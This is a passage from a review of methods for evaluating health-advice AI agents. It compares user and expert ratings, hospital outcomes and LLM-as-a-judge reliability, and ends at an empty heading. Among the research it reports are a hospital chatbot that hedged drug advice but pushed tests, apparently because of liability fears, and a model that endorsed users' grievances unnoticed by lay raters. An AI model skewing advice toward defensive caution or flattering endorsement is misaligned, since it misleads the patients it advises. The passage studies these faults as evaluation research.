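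These percentages don't contradict the Oxford trial, because the two studies measured different things. Breda and colleagues checked whether the agent's list included the right diagnosis, while Bean and colleagues checked whether the user could name it afterwards. A SymptomAI user could have received a list that included the right diagnosis but remembered only the most frightening condition on it.

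### How far a self-reported diagnosis can serve as truth

Users can misremember or misunderstand what a doctor told them, and the doctor can also be wrong. Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10–15% of clinical encounters end in a diagnostic error. If 10% of the reported diagnoses were wrong and never matched the list, an agent with a true accuracy of 80% would score 72%, and one with 60% would score 54%. Such random errors lower both scores and narrow the gap but leave the better agent ahead. Self-reports are therefore more reliable for comparing agents than for measuring one agent's accuracy.

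Some errors could systematically inflate SymptomAI's apparent accuracy. Some users already had a diagnosis when they started the conversation. A person whose doctor has explained heel pain as plantar fasciitis may describe it in the doctor's terms, which makes the agent's task easier. Others saw SymptomAI's list before they saw a doctor. They could have repeated its suggestions to the doctor, or later remembered one of them as the doctor's opinion. Researchers could check for these effects by reporting results separately for people diagnosed before and after the chat, and by asking users whether they told the doctor about the list.

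Another limit is that only some users have a diagnosis to report. About 40,000 people enrolled, about a third of them completed a conversation, and fewer than a tenth of those provided a usable diagnosis. Someone whose sore throat cleared up in three days probably never saw a doctor, so the sample is likely to contain too many lasting or worrying problems. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations that contained too little information for a diagnosis. This is reasonable for comparing lists, but it leaves out the users who explained themselves worst, who should benefit most from an agent that asks good questions.

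Breda and colleagues had the physicians judge whether each reported diagnosis fitted the symptoms, which is worth copying. But if physicians discard every diagnosis that looks odd, they will also remove the unusual cases where both they and the agent were wrong. It is better to publish the result with and without the doubtful diagnoses.

### What happened at the hospital

In the Chinese hospital experiment, Chen and colleagues used hospital records instead of patients' memories. Physicians prescribed something in 87% of visits by patients without access to the chatbot, and access lowered that share by 4.6 percentage points. Access also raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

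If access made no difference to the 83% of patients who never used the chatbot, then it lowered prescriptions by about 27 points (4.6 ÷ 0.17) and raised tests by about 16 points among the 17% who did. These effects are very large for a conversation before an appointment, and they apply only to the kind of patient who chose to use the chatbot.

The changes matched the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a wrong drug can lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary test rarely does. The effects were concentrated among physicians who described themselves as open to patients' input, which is consistent with patients raising the chatbot's advice during visits.

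A rater would probably have approved of these conversations, since a warning about antibiotics and a suggestion to get tested look responsible in a transcript. Across thousands of visits, this advice led physicians to prescribe fewer antibiotics and order more tests. Whether patients benefited is unclear. Fewer antibiotics may be a good thing where doctors overprescribe them, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed, and some of the extra tests may have been pointless. Even when outcomes are measured, deciding whether a change is an improvement still takes clinical judgement. Patients with access were 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant, and some may have gone elsewhere.

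In the surveys, patients with access reported less smooth communication with their physician and less intention to follow the advice. Physicians also thought these patients were less likely to comply, but found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. The records, however, show that these patients bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as everyone else. The surveys were smaller and less precise than the records, and people who answer a survey about their visit may differ from those who don't, for example in how much the visit annoyed them. The records are better evidence about behaviour, and they suggest that asking patients what they intend to do is a weak substitute for measuring what they do.

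### Outcomes that a rating study can add

Few teams can randomise 10,000 hospital visits, but any team that already collects ratings can add a question about understanding, compare the user's next step with a clinician's, and follow up after two weeks.

Right after the chat, before any rating items, the user answers a comprehension question in their own words: "What did the agent advise you to do, and how soon?" A second question, "What would make you get help sooner?", checks whether the user understood conditional advice, such as "go now if...". Someone who hasn't seen the ratings then compares the answers with the transcript. Answering both questions takes the user about a minute. Multiple-choice questions are quicker to score, but the options may remind users of advice they had missed.

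The user says what they plan to do next, choosing from a scale that runs from staying at home to calling an ambulance and includes "see someone today". The physicians already reading the transcript choose from the same scale before they see the user's answer, but they also need an option for "not enough information". Comparing both answers with the agent's advice helps to locate a failure.

| Agent's advice | User's plan | What went wrong |
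|---|---|---|
| Fits the physicians' view | Follows the advice | Nothing |
| Fits the physicians' view | Differs from it | The user misunderstood, disagreed or couldn't follow it |
| Too low or too high | Follows the advice | The agent misled the user |
| Too low or too high | Differs from it | The agent was wrong, and the user may or may not have done better |

High user ratings are most dangerous in the third row, because a user who trusts bad advice has good reason to be satisfied with it.

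*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* scored the urgency levels from 1 to 4 and subtracted the correct level from the chatbot's. The same method works for users' plans. A user who plans to see a doctor in a few weeks (2) when the physicians say emergency department (4) scores −2. The average alone can mislead, because one user at −2 and another at +2 average to zero. Evaluators should therefore separately report the share of urgent cases in which the user plans to wait too long.

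Patwardhan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, shows a workable way to set the physicians' answer. Five physicians independently judged each of 772 simulated cases without seeing the advice given by the assistant under test, a health assistant from the company Verily. The most common answer counted as correct, and ties generally went to the more urgent level. The assistant under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases, above the 5% limit the team had set in advance. The tie rule is cautious, but it turns some disputed cases into errors by the agent, so a study should check whether the result changes without it. Five physicians per case is expensive, and two, with a third when they disagree, would be enough for many rating studies.

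It takes almost no extra effort to ask users about their plan both before and after the chat. Without the first answer, researchers would credit the agent with right choices that users would have made anyway. To show that the agent is better than a web search, a study also needs a control group, as in the Oxford trial.

**A follow-up message after two weeks** should ask what the user did, whether they saw a health professional, what that person said, and whether the problem has gone away. The last question matters because someone who correctly stayed at home has no diagnosis to report. Researchers should expect few useful replies. At SymptomAI's rate of about 9%, a team that wants 200 reported diagnoses needs about 2,300 users. Participants in that study were unpaid, so even a small payment might raise the rate. Recruiting people who already have an appointment also helps, although many who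 answered the follow-up in the visit-preparation study had not yet seen a clinician.

Researchers can use these answers to check the ratings. They can compare the share of users who planned to wait longer than the physicians advised in conversations that users scored 4 or 5 with the share in low-scoring conversations. If the shares are similar, user satisfaction doesn't indicate whether people will get care in time. The same comparison using the physicians' ratings would show whether physicians notice the conversations that users misunderstood.

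## Why users and experts judge the same conversation differently

Users and experts sometimes give different ratings because users are easily pleased or experts are out of touch. The difference can also have other causes, such as two questionnaires that asked about different things. The kind of disagreement narrows down the possible causes, so it is worth identifying first.

### Four kinds of disagreement

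Users and experts may prefer the same system to different degrees. In the 50-persona test by Heydari and colleagues, lay readers and experts both favoured the Personal Health Agent, but experts favoured it by a much wider margin.

Users and experts may also have opposite preferences. In *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) describe a study by Kim and colleagues that compared ChatGPT's answers about sleep with those of sleep specialists. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers more helpful, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more empathic.

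Users and experts sometimes favour the same system on average but disagree about which conversations were good, so their ratings hardly correlate. The visit-preparation study by Tan and colleagues is the closest example, although its data could not rule out a modest correlation.

Finally, users and experts can agree on content but not on tone. *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) tested COACH, a GPT-4o tool that gives cancer patients and survivors lifestyle advice based on their diary-app entries. Its evaluation method, QUORUM, collects separate ratings from users, experts and developers. Nineteen users mostly agreed that the advice fitted their situation (3.90 out of 5), and six cancer-information specialists mostly agreed that the health information was correct (4.02). The users rated the tone 4.32, while the specialists rated it 3.73.

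| Kind of disagreement | Example | What the raters judged | Consequence for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference, different strength | Heydari and colleagues, complete agent | Scripted conversations | Either group would pick the same system |
| Opposite preference | Kim and colleagues | Single answers | Someone has to decide whose view counts |
| Little or no correlation | Tan and colleagues | Users' own conversations | User scores can't locate the conversations that experts would fail |
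| Agreement on content, not tone | Ng and colleagues | Single answers | Tone needs separate items and separate scores |

Most research on the causes also used single answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and found none with repeated interaction. In one of the ten, raters found ChatGPT and bowel specialists equally empathic overall, but ChatGPT did worse in excerpts from multi-turn consultations, which suggests that repeated interaction matters.

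### What users miss

Users can notice a missing warning only if they know it should be there. Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, give the example of gallstones larger than 3 cm, which are more likely to lead to cancer. An answer that omits this risk will look complete to a user who doesn't know about it.

In that study, 64 patients in Germany and 15 specialist physicians rated individual answers to 100 questions from an online forum. Each question had one answer from GPT-4 and one from the forum's physicians. Specialists flagged 16 of the GPT-4 answers as potentially harmful and rated them less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59). Patients rated the flagged answers as highly as the others, which the researchers call alarming.

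The finding is weaker than it sounds. Three specialists read each answer, and in 15 of the 16 cases only one of them saw danger. If the danger in those cases was real, the other two missed it too. The drop in the specialists' scores is also partly circular, because the specialist who flagged an answer was one of the three who scored it. Nobody asked the patients about harm; they rated only empathy and whether the answer would have helped them.

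*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) also used single answers, from the now very old GPT-3. Four physicians sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. Lay people then judged these answers mixed with doctors' answers, without knowing the source of each.

| Lay people's judgement | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
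| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People apparently trusted "low accuracy" AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. However, an answer counted as "low accuracy" if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" accurate, even if none called it wrong. These physicians also seem to have known that an AI wrote the answers, while six others who did not know the source found the AI's answers about as accurate as the doctors'. Some of the lay people's trust may therefore look misplaced only because the physicians who set the standard were too distrustful of the AI.

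A better test is to tell lay readers what to look for. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Users Cannot See*, using single replies from GPT-5.6 to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. They focused on a fault called "endorsement", which includes agreeing with the user about what caused a problem or who was in the wrong. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay adults used versions of the same nine-item checklist. The lay majority found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked.

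When told to act as a close friend rather than a therapist, the model endorsed more and offered fewer alternative ways of seeing the situation. Lay readers still rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). A developer who relied on helpfulness ratings would have missed the difference.

It is less clear that endorsement is unusually hard to detect. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could be from 42% to 75%, and lay readers found only 67% of the instances in which a reply offered another perspective. The experts also had trouble agreeing on endorsement (kappa = 0.40). Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone.

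Patients notice some omissions. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated replies from a chatbot and from physicians to messages from people with cancer. For messages about medical decisions, 45% of the panel's ratings of physicians' replies were "mostly" or "fully" complete, compared with only 15% for the chatbot's. For patient education, the difference was not significant. A general explanation may look complete to almost anyone, but a patient facing a decision can tell when a reply hasn't settled it.

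### What experts misjudge

Experts often have to guess how an answer will affect someone else. Skjuve and colleagues asked 123 young people aged 16 to 20 and 31 professionals to compare pairs of single answers about mental health, one written by GPT-4 and the other from ung.no, a Norwegian public advice service. Among the professionals, 16% complained that a GPT-4 answer was too detailed or hard to take in, compared with 1% of the young people, and 23% complained that it was too factual, compared with 9%. The professionals evidently expected difficulties that few of these readers had.

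The experts may still be right about other readers. The participants were pupils in a classroom, reading questions that other people had asked, and the researchers had left out questions about suicidal thoughts, sexual abuse and eating disorders. A distressed teenager alone at night might find the same answer cold or too long.

In the QUORUM study, 22 of the cancer specialists' 79 remarks said that the advice was not in basic Dutch. About a quarter of the remarks concerned tone or language use, including exclamation marks, commands and phrases that sounded condescending. But users described the advice as easy to understand. Ng and colleagues suspect that their users were better educated than the people the specialists usually help. Each user judged whether the text suited one person, whereas a specialist probably had a wide range of patients in mind. Recruiting users who find reading difficult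 would show whether the specialists' concern is justified.

Experts can also misjudge advice when they lack context about the user. COACH told one user to seek help from friends and family, but that person found social contact exhausting. It recommended strategies to another user who had already tried them without success. A specialist without the diary or the person's history would probably have found both pieces of advice sensible.

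Neither group's scores showed how often COACH misread the diary. Two developers checked 66 of its claims about users' data and found that 21% were inconsistent with the entries. The specialists couldn't have caught such errors because they never saw the diaries. The users could have, but their ratings didn't indicate a serious problem. The developers didn't check the same answers that the users rated, so those answers may have contained fewer errors, but it seems more likely that people don't check a plausible summary of their own week.

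### Different questions

Much of the gap between users and experts can disappear when both answer the same question. Armbruster and colleagues asked patients and specialists the same question about empathy. On the five-point scale, patients rated ChatGPT 1.48 points higher than the forum's physicians, and specialists rated it 1.42 points higher.

Skjuve and colleagues also gave both groups the same questions, and found no significant difference between them after correcting for the number of tests. Their conclusion that young people and professionals apply almost the same criteria is slightly too strong, because one comparison narrowly missed the corrected threshold (p = 0.013, against 0.0125) and 31 professionals are too few to rule out a moderate difference. ChatGPT was the clear favourite of 52% of the young people and 42% of the professionals, while 19% and 35%, respectively, favoured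 the human answers.

By contrast, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave the two groups no questions in common. Ten lay people and five physicians read single answers from three models to 30 posts on a medical forum. The researchers report that physicians told the models apart while lay people rated them about equally.

| Model | Lay: gives clear steps | Lay: easy to understand | Lay: trustworthy | Physicians: accurate | Physicians: complete |
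|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 4.36 | 3.83 | 3.98 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.87 | 4.03 | 3.91 | 3.65 | 3.24 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 2.98 |

Lay people saw a clear difference in how far the answers told them what to do, and their ranking of the models on this measure matched the physicians' rankings for accuracy and completeness. Their ranking for ease of understanding was the reverse. The two differences nearly cancel out, so the three lay averages lie between 3.89 and 4.06. The physicians weren't asked how easy the answers were to understand, and they might well have agreed with the lay people about that too.

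Comparing patients and experts across separate studies is even riskier. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, 328 patients were more satisfied with ChatGPT-3.5's answers than with those of official institutions, by 0.70 points on a seven-point scale. Earlier expert evaluations had found the two comparable. The experts took part in other studies, so the apparent gap between patients and experts may partly reflect different questions and materials.

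### Experts with a connection to the project

The health coaches who preferred Heydari and colleagues' coaching agent came from the panel that had helped shape it. Raters in other studies had similar ties to what they judged. All 31 professionals in the Norwegian study worked for ung.no, the service whose answers they compared with ChatGPT's. The service's guidelines probably influenced both its answers and the professionals' idea of a good answer. The researchers removed most references to the service, but staff could still have recognised its house style.

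The specialists in the QUORUM study worked for kanker.nl, and COACH took its health information from that organisation's website. This may have helped the AI, because the specialists were less likely to object to their own organisation's material, although they were well placed to notice if COACH distorted it.

Knowing an answer's source can also bias experts. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers for accuracy, strength and completeness, while ratings from physicians who didn't know showed no significant difference. A study can avoid both problems by hiding the source and recruiting at least some experts from outside the project.

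### Noise and ceilings

Random error can make a shared preference look weaker in one group. Suppose both users and experts would choose system A 80% of the time if they read carefully, but users choose at random in 40% of comparisons. Users would then choose system A 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the time, and experts would appear more discerning even though both groups have the same standard.

User and expert judgments can also differ because user ratings are already close to the maximum. Users of the German rheumatology chatbots that Wilhelmi and colleagues tested "liked" 92.9% of the replies they rated. A better version could gain at most about seven points on that measure, however large the improvement looked to a rheumatologist. This ceiling effect doesn't explain the result for the Personal Health Agent, because the two groups differed in their rankings as well as their scores.

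Noise in the ratings also weakens the correlation between the two groups' scores. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the reliability of the panels' average scores was only 0.49 for physicians and 0.50 for lay people. Even if the two groups agreed perfectly apart from random error, the expected correlation would be about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.49.

Lay ratings correlated with the physicians' ratings of logical consistency at 0.29 on average, but with their ratings of medical accuracy at only 0.03. Dividing by 0.49 gives roughly 0.59 and 0.07. These estimates are rough, since each correlation comes from only 30 questions, but they suggest that lay people can judge whether an answer is logically consistent but not whether it is medically accurate. This is stronger evidence that users miss errors than the over-trust studies provide, because it doesn't depend on sorting answers into good and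 bad.

Random error is a poor explanation for Kim and colleagues' result or for the difference over COACH's tone. It can't plausibly reverse a clear preference, and it doesn't shift a group's average except near the ends of the scale. One harsh rater can't explain the difference over tone either, because all six specialists gave COACH a lower average for tone than the users did. But the users and specialists rated different sets of answers, which could account for part of the difference.

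### When users want different advice

Users sometimes understand the advice but reject it. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* tested this with 200 adults at a large workplace in Bangalore. Participants read scripted multi-turn conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Two chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same diagnosis. One then followed clinical guidelines, while the other recommended what local doctors often prescribe, such as antibiotics for the cold. No experts rated the conversations, but two local physicians helped write both treatment plans.

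Among the first 100 participants, 54% preferred the chatbot that departed from the guidelines, which is not significantly more than half. But 72% of people with no more than twelve years of school preferred it, compared with 36% of those with a degree. Many participants did not consider being told to rest to be advice, and one said, "We can take rest by ourselves."

Participants also called the prescribing chatbot "more empathetic" and "more human", although the conversations were otherwise equivalent. People may judge an agent's manner more favorably when they like its advice. If users and experts disagree about tone, evaluators should check whether they also disagree about the advice.

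For the second 100 participants, the guideline chatbot added a short explanation, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. This time, 85% preferred it. That is a large change, but only this chatbot gave a reason. A third version that gave an equally confident reason for taking antibiotics would show whether people were responding to the facts or to being given an explanation.

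### Satisfaction and quality in ordinary care

Researchers disagreed about patients' ratings of their care long before chatbots existed. Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care*, studied 236 vulnerable older patients in the United States. Patients who reported better communication gave their care higher ratings, but those who received technically better care did not.

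*A Systematic Review of Evidence on the Links Between Patient Experience and Clinical Safety and Effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) reached a more favourable conclusion. Across 55 studies, better patient experiences generally went with safer and more effective care. The two findings are compatible because good clinics may both communicate well and treat well, which links the two across clinics even if an individual patient can't tell whether a particular prescription was right. Hospitals and clinics also have staff who examine patients and correct mistakes, so the link may not hold for an AI agent that people use alone.

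### Combining the two sets of ratings

Suppose users rate system A 4.6 out of 5 on average and system B 4.1, but A fails the experts' safety review in 8% of conversations and B in 1%. Over 10,000 conversations, A would fail about 800 times and B about 100.

One option is to set a maximum safety failure rate, say 2%, before seeing any results, and then choose by user rating among the systems that meet it. A would be excluded however highly users rated it. The argument for this rule is that a pleasant conversation doesn't make up for dangerous advice, and that users can't factor in a danger they don't notice. Clinicians may also be better at judging safety than overall merit. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), they agreed with each other more often about safety than about which response they preferred overall.

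A threshold needs a precise definition of failure. In the study by Armbruster and colleagues, 16% of ChatGPT's answers would have failed if one worried physician was enough, but only 1% if two of the three had to agree. The team also needs enough conversations, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. B would need a result like six failures in 600 to show that its rate is below 2%. Under this rule, all systems that pass also count as equally safe, even if one fails twice as often as another.

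A weighted sum puts both results on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them, where w is the weight of the user rating:

score = w × (user rating − 1) ÷ 4 + (1 − w) × share of conversations that pass

With equal weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.91, and B scores 0.5 × 0.775 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.88, so A wins. At these weights, a half-point gain in user satisfaction offsets a 12.5-percentage-point increase in safety failures. B wins only if safety gets more than about 64% of the weight. If the analyst divides the user rating by 5 instead, that threshold falls to 59%, so an arbitrary choice of conversion can change the winner.

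To set the weights, the team has to state how much satisfaction it would give up for a given improvement. It can then sort through dozens of versions quickly. The weighted sum is reasonable for sleep tips or for versions that have already passed a safety threshold, but not for deciding whether 8% is acceptable.

Reporting user and expert ratings separately keeps the most information. Readers can then apply their own standards, and a hospital's may be stricter than a fitness app maker's. Chi and colleagues recommend a layered evaluation of this kind, which uses user ratings, checks for specific behaviours and automated monitoring to answer separate questions. The drawback is that readers must still decide how to weigh the two results, and a company can emphasise the more favourable one.

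Averages within each group can also mislead. QUORUM keeps its three perspectives separate but averages the measures within each one. For COACH, the developers' three measures average about 85%, even though a fifth of its claims about people's diaries were wrong.

For a release decision, the threshold is the best of these rules. The team should publish both sets of results whichever system it chooses, along with users' ratings of the conversations that failed. If A's users rated those conversations 4.7, they are unlikely to protect themselves from its mistakes. If they rated them 2.5, a low rating could trigger a review.

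User ratings still matter for safety, because people who dislike B may go elsewhere. If they turned to a source that failed 10% of the time, B would remain the safer choice overall unless more than about three quarters of its users left. That is a large share, but a very unpopular agent could lose that many.

### When expert standards are paternalistic

A safety threshold lets experts veto something users may want. Critics can fairly ask why a professional's idea of good advice should overrule that of the person who has to live with it. Professionals don't bear the cost of a day off work or a clinic visit, and one participant in Bangalore linked the need for medicine to this kind of pressure.

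The objection is weak when the preference depends on a factual mistake. Antibiotics won't cure a cold, so they won't get anyone back to work sooner. It is also weak when someone else bears the risk. Unnecessary antibiotics contribute to resistant infections in other people, and a toddler with diarrhoea can't choose between treatments.

The case against deferring to experts is much stronger on matters of style or house policy. In the Norwegian study, 13% of the professionals but only 2% of the young people objected to how ChatGPT's answers handled diagnoses. Avoiding diagnoses may be a sensible policy for an advice service, but breaking that policy is not in itself a safety failure. Agreeing with a user is not in itself a safety failure either. Chi and colleagues accept that it can be right when somebody has treated the user unfairly, so a reviewer should have to explain why a particular endorsement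 was dangerous.

Experts should be able to fail a conversation only for a harm on a list that the team wrote beforehand with patients, and they should name the harm and who would suffer it. Complaints about length, warmth or wording should go into a separate score. If users and experts still disagree about the advice, the team can tell a sample of users the fact that worries the experts and ask for their preference again. If their preference doesn't change and nobody else is at risk, the team should report the experts' objection but not count it as a safety failure.

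## What automatic judges can and cannot replace

The experts in Heydari and colleagues' 50-persona test needed about 270 hours, which is far too long for a developer who changes an agent every week. Many teams therefore use an automatic judge, a language model that scores another model's answers or conversations. Judges are fairly good at checking whether an answer contains something that a physician has listed in advance. They are much worse at detecting when something important is missing, and there is little evidence about how well they judge whole conversations.

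### How a judge works

For the woman who asked about sleep and then mentioned a tight chest, the judge receives the transcript, one criterion (such as "asked when the tightness began"), and an instruction to answer "met" or "not met" with a short reason. It might answer "met" because the agent asked this in its third reply. The evaluator repeats this for every criterion, and an ordinary program adds up the points, as it would for a physician's verdicts.

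Some teams put all the criteria into one request, which is cheaper. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate request for each criterion, which keeps one verdict from influencing the next. Judges can also grade an answer on a scale or choose the better of two answers. The reason a judge gives for its verdict helps a person check it, but that reason comes from the same model and can be convincing even when the verdict is wrong.

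The use of LLMs as judges has spread quickly in health research. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 7 health studies that used them in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. OpenAI models were judges in 90 of the 134 studies, and the most common single model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

The main arguments for automatic judges are cost, speed and repeatability. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, using questions and rubrics from HealthBench. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. The grading covered 41,180 criteria. At one minute each, a physician would need nearly 700 hours to grade them, and nobody on the team had clinical training.

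An automatic judge also doesn't get tired or stricter over a week, which helps a team compare this month's agent with last month's. However, when Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models as judges of German hospital documents in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, rerunning them with different random seeds changed the pass-or-fail verdicts on roughly 7 to 10% of items.

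An automatic judge's scores can be repeatable but wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tested an AI dental hygiene coach, cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

### HealthBench's check of its grader

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same answers and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709, which is about how well physicians agree with one another.

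F1 combines precision and recall. For the verdict "met", precision is the fraction of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians agreed with, and recall is the fraction of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The averaging matters because one verdict is usually much more common than the other. If physicians mark 77% of criteria as met, a judge that marks every criterion as met gets an F1 of 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is about 0.44. Random verdicts in the same proportions as the physicians' verdicts would score 0.50.

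When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.707 against physicians, while physicians had 0.681 against one another. Kappa is easier to interpret and equals 2 × macro-F1 − 1 if both raters say "met" equally often, which gives about 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for the physicians. On this test, GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians at least as well as they agree with one another, though agreement is low in both cases.

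An automatic judge can agree with physicians and still be wrong, because it may share their errors. Suppose physicians wrongly pass one answer in ten because it sounds confident, and make random slips on another tenth. A judge that wrongly passes the same confident answers but makes no random slips would agree with a typical physician 90% of the time, compared with only 80% for a judge that is always right.

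An average over thousands of criteria can also hide poor results on the few that matter most. A judge could be excellent at recognising plain language but often fail to notice that the agent missed an emergency, and this would barely lower its macro-F1.

### Noticing what is missing

Omissions are a hard test for an automatic judge. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3-70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini to judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete.

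The researchers measured success by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a judge gives a better score to a randomly chosen complete answer than to a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

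Some of the same judges looked better on F1. About 77% of the HealthBench answers in the study counted as incomplete, so a judge that called every answer incomplete would have had an F1 of 0.87 for that verdict. No judge scored higher, except in a test that the researchers set aside as circular. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised GPT-5 Mini's F1 on one scale from 0.54 to 0.67, mostly because it called more answers incomplete, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

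In the circular test, the judges checked HealthBench answers against the physicians' own lists of criteria and reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. However, the "clinician" standard came partly from GPT-4.1, which had already checked the same answers against the same lists. An answer counted as complete if it met at least 75% of its list. The high AUCs therefore mainly show that models give similar results when checking whether an answer meets a written criterion.

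The study's other HealthBench results rely on the same machine-graded labels. These labels also seem harsh, because the answers they grade are the ones HealthBench supplies as ideal. The study's other dataset, MedExpert, provides better evidence because clinicians marked the omissions in 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. The best AUC on that dataset was only 0.56.

Even when the judge and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they often gave different reasons. Their reasons shared the same core omission in 24.6% of these cases, overlapped partly in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. In one case, where a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights, the clinician wanted a warning about weights falling on her abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. A developer who used the judge's reason to improve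 the agent would have fixed a different problem from the one the clinician saw.

The 24.6% figure is uncertain, partly because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, decided whether the reasons matched. Two clinicians might also name different omissions in the same answer, and without knowing how often they do, it is hard to tell how much of the mismatch is specific to the judges. But the AUCs on MedExpert don't depend on GPT-5 Mini's matching, and they are enough to rule out using these judges to filter for incomplete answers.

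### Where judges match experts

Other studies have found much better agreement, mostly on narrower questions. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge and physicians sorted an AI's replies to real patients' questions about surgery into four defined categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the replies (kappa 0.85).

The table compares judges with experts in three more studies, and all its figures are kappas. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* used eye questions written by members of the public. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* used short exam questions with a reference answer, and its best judge was Gemini 3 Flash. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used the majority vote of a ten-model jury to check whether hospital summaries contained certain facts.

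| What was judged | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Eye questions: accuracy | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Eye questions: empathy | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Eye questions: completeness | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Exam questions: correctness | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Hospital summaries: facts present | 0.81 | 0.67 |

On the eye questions, the judge agreed with the senior ophthalmologist about accuracy and empathy more often than a trainee did, but less often about completeness. This fits the results of DeLucia and colleagues. A judge with a reference answer or a list of facts only has to compare two texts, but judging completeness without a list requires knowing what a clinician would have added.

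Automatic judges do best on the narrowest tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of at least 0.97 on tasks such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list, when a clinician checked its work. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automatic judges in health care, also concludes that they come closest to clinicians when the criteria concern observable properties. Judges, like people, seem to do worse on vague questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a mental health study in which judges and people agreed very little, and suggests that the study's ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may explain this.

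With a wider range of criteria, the results are mixed. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five LLM judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. Gemini-2.5-Pro was too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh. In a study by Shi and colleagues (2026), more than 400 physicians rated language models on real clinical cases. Their ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators, according to Bokov and colleagues.

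Li and colleagues conclude from their review that automatic judges often show moderate to strong agreement with experts, but that the level of agreement varies substantially between tasks. A developer therefore can't cite a good result from another study as evidence that a judge will work on sleep coaching or chest symptoms.

### The newest judges tested

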